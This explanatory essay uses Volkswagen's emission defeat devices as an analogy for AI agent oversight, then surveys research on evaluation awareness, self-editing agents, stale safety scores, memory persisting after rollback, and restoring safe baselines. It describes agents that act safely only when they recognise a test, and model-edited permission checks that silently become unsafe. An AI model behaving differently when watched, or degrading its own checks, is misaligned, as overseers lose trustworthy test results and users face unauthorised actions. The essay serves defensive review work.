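1. It finds the standard function that the software uses to look up values on a curve.
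2. It finds pairs of lookups that together set an upper and a lower limit on the same quantity, such as the distance driven after a given time.
3. It extracts the two curves and checks whether any official test schedule stays between them.

The third step is the strongest evidence, because engineers have many reasons to use curves and limits in engine software but few innocent reasons to make it check whether a journey matches an official emission test.

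The researchers ran the tool on 963 firmware images. It finished analyzing 924 of them, taking just under two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device in 406. They estimated that the tool is at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on a dynamometer.

In 73 of the 406 images, the settings disabled every test profile, so the logic was present but inactive. A reviewer would need both the code and the settings to know this. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the control units, wrote the code and that the car makers enabled it. If they are right, a manufacturer could activate the logic by changing a few numbers. Similarly, a small change to a setting in an agent's configuration can activate code that reviewers approved because it was unused.

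Finding the logic also doesn't show that it has any effect, so the researchers checked whether its result could reach the system that recirculates exhaust gas to reduce nitrogen oxides. The result could reach that system in at least 268 images, and in 247 of those the settings made it change how the system worked.

The logic had grown over several years. The documentation called it the "acoustic condition", and its first use was to adjust fuel injection. In documents from 2005, it used no test profiles and affected one or two parts of the engine software. By 2007 it compared the journey with five test profiles, and by 2009 it used seven and affected nine or ten parts. Some later firmware had ten profiles, and four images from December 2014 included the steering-wheel check.

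A reviewer who compared each firmware version with the one before it might have seen only another curve, or another part of the engine reading an existing signal with a harmless name. A search of the complete firmware could find the logic whatever its name and whichever version introduced it.

CurveDiff can find only the kind of logic it was built to detect. Contag and colleagues manually found a defeat device in the Fiat 500X that relied on how long the engine had been running instead of the shape of the journey. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged the device when the paper appeared. The researchers suggest finding such cases automatically by tracing whether sensor data can influence emission controls, which is essentially the path search that a reviewer can apply to an agent.

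They also describe an older case that looks more like ordinary maintenance. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors fixed a stalling problem in some Cadillacs by using a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. Official tests ran with the air conditioning off, so they did not detect that the richer mixture raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. A path search from the air-conditioning signal to the fuel mixture would have shown regulators what else to test.

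Firmware analysis has continued since then. Domke and Burger's *10 years of Dieselgate* describes how Felix Domke, a co-author of the 2017 paper, examined the software of dozens of engine controllers. He reports that, more often than not, courts eventually classed the suspicious logic he found as a defeat device. Kirill Levchenko, another co-author of the 2017 paper, said in a UC San Diego announcement that dynamometer testing was no longer enough.

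### When the model recognises the test

The researchers could find Volkswagen's test-detection logic because it was in the firmware. Evaluation awareness is in the model, so a path search of the configuration would not find it.

Paired runs can miss its effects too, because their "live" half usually takes place in a sandbox. Suppose an agent always asks before deleting if its model thinks it is in a test, and otherwise asks with probability q. Let s be the share of staging runs that the model takes for tests, l the share of live-looking sandbox runs, and u the share of real use. The paired runs then show a difference of

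(s − l)(1 − q),

while the actual difference between staging and real use is

(s − u)(1 − q).

For example, suppose the model classifies 95% of staging runs, 90% of live-looking runs and 5% of real use as tests, and never asks when it classifies the work as real. The paired runs would show a difference of 5 percentage points, but the actual difference between staging and real use would be 90. With 100 runs of each kind, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so a reviewer could easily conclude that the environment made no difference.

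The formulas also show that recognising tests is harmless if it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. If the agent always asks, q is 1 and both differences are zero. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to distrust reassuring test results, but not evidence that the agent behaves badly in live use.

To interpret paired runs, a reviewer needs to know how often the model takes the live-looking half for a test. The reviewer can give the model a mixture of records from sandbox runs and real use and ask which are which. If the model can't tell them apart, the sandbox is probably realistic enough for that model. This measures what the model can recognise when asked, but the model may not consider the question during ordinary work.

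A reviewer can also count how often the model mentions, in its written reasoning, that it is in a test. The count is likely to be too low, because the model may recognise a test without writing that down. Some developers publish such rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but only for their own tests. A team has to measure the rate in its own test environment, and again when it changes the model.

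Removing obvious signs such as the word "staging" makes tests more realistic, but it can also make the paired runs harder to interpret. If the model still recognises both halves as tests from some other sign, s and l become equal and the measured difference falls to zero, even though the actual difference can remain almost as large as before.

The equivalent of the road test is to compare test runs with records of real work. If an agent deletes files, a team could compare how often it asks before deleting in tests and in real work, using similar requests. If the true rates differed by 90 percentage points, ten runs of each kind would usually reveal it. To limit the risk, the team could hold each deletion until a person approves it, as long as the agent sees no sign of the hold before it decides whether to ask.

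Comparisons between an agent's behaviour in tests and its behaviour on real requests need care, because real requests may differ from test tasks in ways that justify different behaviour. These comparisons also give little information about rare situations. If an opportunity to do serious harm comes up once in ten thousand requests, a team may have no live example to compare with its tests.

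## Whether restoring the original restores safe behaviour

Restoring the approved original configuration makes an agent safe only if that configuration is safe now and the restoration undoes everything that later changes did. In the staging example, restoring the original would make the tests informative again, but the original was never safe. Other originals were safe when reviewers approved them, but conditions have changed since. A restored agent may keep memories or permissions from the replaced configuration.

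### A permission check that went out of date

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied small programs that decide whether an agent may act. The programs had four kinds of task:

- release data only to a session that currently has permission;
- write files only inside a permitted folder;
- run a tool only within the limits of an approval;
- act for a simulated user only with that user's agreement.

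Permissions change between requests, and a separate log records what each program does. A program is fully correct only if it also completes all permitted work, so one that refuses every request doesn't qualify. Each program started as a correct original, which language models then edited over several rounds, with two proposals per round, usually to make it cheaper to run.

In one group of tasks, a full permission check uses 12 units, while checking whether a permission token has changed uses 1. An obvious way to use fewer units is to store the first result and reuse it until the token's version number changes. This works until the service introduces delegated permission, where one person's permission depends on a grant to somebody else. Revoking that grant cancels the permission but leaves the token's version number unchanged, so the stored result is still used even though it is now wrong.

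| Event | Token version | Still permitted? | Original program | Program with stored result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 1 | yes | checks, then acts | checks, stores the result, acts |
| Second request | 1 | yes | checks, then acts | reuses the result, acts |
| Someone revokes the earlier grant | 1 | no | – | – |
| Third request | 1 | no | checks, then refuses | reuses the result, acts without permission |

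The researchers ran 72 such histories with three editing models and revealed a new dependency after four rounds. The dependency was delegation in half of the histories, and in the rest a resource could move to a higher security class without any change to the token. The initial tests covered neither case. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 had passed the initial tests but were now unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did all 72 originals.

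The originals remained safe because they query the permission service every time and work regardless of when permissions change. The researchers chose originals with this property, so the result doesn't show that old versions are generally safer. It does suggest that a slow version that checks everything afresh is a better baseline to fall back on than a fast one that relies on stored results.

### Old scores can keep an unsafe version running

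A team may have a safe version in its archive and still run an unsafe one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed this with 48 histories that used two existing systems for evolving programs, OpenEvolve and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both systems keep an archive of programs with their scores. In 22 histories, choosing by the old scores after the new dependency appeared selected an unsafe program and kept selecting it through 100 edits, even though the archive contained a correct program.

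In one history, the program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero under the new tests. The archive already held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, but selection by the old scores returned the third program every time. When the researchers recomputed the scores, the system switched to the thirteenth program before anyone wrote new code.

They then continued all 48 histories to 60 edits, once with the old scores and once after refreshing scores and feedback at the twentieth edit:

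| Scores used | Unsafe on the expanded tests | Fully correct | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

The independent tests combined events in ways that the other tests did not, and no one used them to choose or edit programs. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but a single version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated that number, so the program then treated its old decision on request B as current. Refreshing scores can't find this kind of fault, because the tests that produce the scores never interleave the two requests.

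The same thing happened with Casbin, a real library for enforcing access rules. Selecting programs by old scores led to unsafe choices in 12 of 24 histories, while selecting by current tests led to none. This time the failures occurred with Sonnet, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

### What runs and what the agent edits next

An agent that improves itself has to choose a version to run and a version to edit, and the two can differ. In the 72 histories with a new dependency, Zhang, Wang and colleagues varied whether each choice relied on old or current tests. They counted unsafe versions over the six rounds after the change, which gives 432 choices of each kind:

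| Tests for the version to edit | Tests for the version to run | Unsafe versions edited | Unsafe versions run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 47 | 132 |
| Current | Old | 0 | 132 |
| Old | Current | 46 | 0 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the version to be edited did not help the people affected by the running agent. In 123 of the 132 unsafe cases, the latest proposals already included one that passed. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the running version first.

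Which version a model edits still affects how quickly it finds a repair. The researchers took 42 failed programs and gave the editing models the same information about each failure. After six rounds, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with one when they edited the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point, so a team with a strong editing model may gain little by returning to the original.

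### When the gate rejects everything

Rejecting a bad proposal usually leaves the current version in place, which is safe only if the current version is.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared this rule with one that falls back to the original, giving both the same failed programs, proposals and test results. In 14 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol or Sonnet as editor, the current program and both proposals failed. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while falling back to the original restored safety.

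Such failures also persisted in a longer experiment, which followed 198 related histories, with full testing from the fourth round. From then on, 346 rounds ended with an unsafe program running. In every one, the gate had detected the fault and rejected all the candidates, and the same code kept running. All but one of these rounds involved Qwen3 Coder, and they came from only nine starting programs, so the count is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Still, better tests alone would not have helped, because the tests had already found the fault.

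### A fallback has to pass today's tests

The last approved version can be unsafe too. For each of the 72 histories, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the most recent program that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe, 15 made other errors and 37 were fully correct. Automatically returning to the last approved version would have restored an unsafe program in more than a quarter of cases.

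In another experiment, a new requirement for receipts made every earlier program, including the original, fail in all 24 histories. With nothing safe to restore, the safe choice was to pause until a proposal passed. The editing models repaired 23 of the histories in one round and the last in two, so pausing prevented just one round of unsafe running compared with keeping the failed program. Slower repairs or more actions per round would have made the difference larger. Pausing also stops permitted work, so a team needs another way to do urgent jobs.

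These results give a simple order of choice after a failed review:

1. Run the current version if it passes the current tests.
2. Otherwise, run a stored version that passes them.
3. If none passes, pause the actions at risk.

The rule doesn't require giving up all improvements. In a separate study of 288 histories with unchanged rules, the researchers measured how much each approach reduced the cost of routine work after 12 rounds:

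| Approach | Fully correct at the end | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never change the original | 288 | 0% |
| Edit for efficiency, keep the current version after rejection | 193 | 60.9% |
| Run a stored version that passes current checks, or pause | 288 | 43.5% |
| Apply the full tests from the first round | 288 | 43.4% |

The stored-version rule saved between 22% on tool approvals and 78% on session permissions, not counting the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the edits saved. At 100 batches per version, total costs including testing were about 35% below those of the original.

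All of this assumes that the original and the tests were correct. The researchers built the tasks themselves, and the agents edited short programs instead of prompts or memories. When the researchers let models revise the notes and history selection of simulated airline and retail agents, six rounds of changes had no clear effect on task success or unauthorised actions. The study is strong evidence about what selection rules do once an unsafe version exists, but it doesn't measure how often agents produce one.

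### Restoring the prompt but not the memory

The programs in that study were self-contained, so replacing one removed all of its logic. An agent with a memory is harder to restore. *Layered Mutability* reports a small experiment by Krti Tallam, who gave GPT-4.1 mini a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. An edited version described it as concise and decisive. During a training phase with the edited version, simulated users repeatedly asked for fast answers with few caveats, and the agent chose what to remember.

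The agent then advised on five ambiguous problems: an urgent security patch, a suspicious payment, a possible data breach, a vague clause in a vendor's contract and a barely tested software fix. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 on how strongly it showed the decisive style.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | original | none | 2.0 |
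| Edit only | edited | none | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | edited | from the training phase | 7.0 |
| Restored | original | from the training phase | 5.4 |

The share of the change that remained after the restoration was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

A reviewer who compared only the prompts would have found an exact match with the original, even though about two-thirds of the change in style remained.

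The result is suggestive at best, because it comes from five tasks and one model family, and the judge was from the same family. The memories also recorded what users had explicitly asked for, so a decisive answer may be a sensible response to a stored request. It would help to add a condition that pairs the original description with memories collected under that same description. If that agent also scored about 5.4, the users' requests would explain the result, and the edited description would have had no lasting effect of its own.

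In a later pilot, Tallam used two model families, ten tasks and 50 memories about unrelated technical matters. Tallam measured how far each answer was in meaning from the control's answer. For GPT-4o mini, the distance was 0.153 with the edited prompt alone and 0.149 with the original prompt restored but the memories still present. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the distances were 0.130 and 0.145. Tallam concludes that the pilot can't separate the lasting effect of memory from the effect of adding any extra text to the context.

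The pilot also compared the control only with itself, so the control's distance was zero by definition. Without a second control run, nobody knows how much of the 0.15 is ordinary variation. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a better standard, which counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same agent.

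Other evidence suggests that the content of memories matters. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories made tool calls worse in every model tested, while neutral memories had little effect. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that shortening the context did not reliably reset changes in an agent's persona after long coding sessions.

### Removing the bad parts or restoring a full copy

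A team may prefer to delete only the harmful components. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for an agent that writes skills from its own experience. The agent's success rate on 50 command-line tasks peaked at 62.3% with 105 skills, then fell to 50.0% as the collection grew to 179.

Removing the eight skills identified as harmful recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Also removing every skill descended from them brought the recovery to 6.7 points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a version-control system, had influenced two later skills for merging and rebasing. After the researchers removed the faulty skill, the other two remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

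Shang and colleagues showed that selective removal can fail even with a perfect record of ancestry. They also call the damage irreversible, but their experiment does not establish this because they did not test restoring the stored collection of 105 skills. The model's parameters had not changed, so restoring a full copy from the peak should bring back about the same performance. With only 50 tasks, the confidence intervals were about 30 points wide, so the exact shares recovered are very uncertain.

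### What a restorable baseline must include

An agent's next action depends on the task x, its configuration H, the model M and the state of the outside world E. Its behaviour is therefore a probability distribution,

P(action | x, H, M, E).

If the model keeps nothing between calls, restoring all of H while M and E stay the same must restore the distribution. Tallam makes the same point about a planned experiment, in which restoring the prompt and clearing the memory gives the model exactly the same input as the control. If a difference persists after a restoration and isn't due to chance, the reviewer can look for a part of H that nobody restored, a different model or a changed world, since one of these must be the cause.

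The consequences of an incomplete baseline depend on what is missing:

| Part left out | What can happen after the restoration |
|---|---|
| Memory | the agent keeps following habits it stored under later versions |
| Tools and skills | the agent rebuilds a removed skill from what remains |
| Permissions | the original instructions run with powers that no reviewer approved for them |
| Tests and scores | the gate trusts results from outdated conditions |
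| Model version | the original configuration behaves in an unfamiliar way |

For tools and skills, *OBLIVION* (2026) lists the places where a revoked skill can survive: helper programs, data formats, memory entries, registry records and logs of earlier tasks. A reviewer can use the list to check that a restoration is complete.

But some records must never go back in time. Suppose reviewers approved a baseline in March, when the agent could use a supplier's account, and the supplier withdrew access in April. Restoring every permission in May would bring the access back. The restored agent should have only

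baseline permissions ∩ permissions still in force,

that is, the permissions found in both sets. The same applies to single-use approvals the agent has already spent, users' requests to delete their data, and the list of payments already made. *Always-On Agents* warns that restarting an agent from an old state can repeat actions and revive authority it has used up.

The reviewer therefore needs to sort the agent's memory before a restoration. The reviewer can restore the approved memories, carry forward records of withdrawals and completed actions, and review anything else the agent has learned since. That last group will often contain useful facts, but each one the reviewer keeps makes the result less like the approved baseline, so the agent needs separate tests with the combined memory.

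A restored agent may also make the same changes again. In EVOMAL, an experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents copied the pattern of eight planted harmful skills into skills of their own. After the researchers removed the planted skills, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to normal at once, but agents using Qwen3 were still writing and storing the pattern in 68% of tasks by the fifth round. The harm there was deliberate, but an agent may also repeat a change because an ordinary need recurs. In the staging example, a restored agent would probably propose the header edit again. A reviewer should therefore test the agent a second time after it has resumed changing itself.

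### What no rollback can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's internal state, which is data and can always go back to an earlier version, from the state of the world, which often can't. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exactly reversing an action in the world:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without help from anyone else;
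- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Reading a leaked document takes only a moment, and after that no backup can meet the third requirement.

Restoring an old copy can also erase other people's work. In file experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a snapshot brought back the original contents but erased later work whenever somebody else had edited the file. A method that merged the versions kept the later work if the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In their database tests, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added to it later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against the original would have passed despite the lost row.

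Little research covers this part of recovery. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* reviewed, only 27 offered any way to roll back, and none measured how well a system reverses the outside effects of actions taken under lapsed permission.

Teams have more options before an action than after it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that can't. For example, a refund can compensate for a wrong charge, but an email can't be unsent. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back a task's external effects until the whole task passes validation, and discards them if it fails.

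Holding actions back matters more when full comparisons with the baseline are infrequent. If a fault enters the configuration at a random time between monthly comparisons, it stays there for about 15 days on average before the next comparison. An agent that sends 40 emails a day would send about 600 in that time, and restoring its configuration would not recall any of them.
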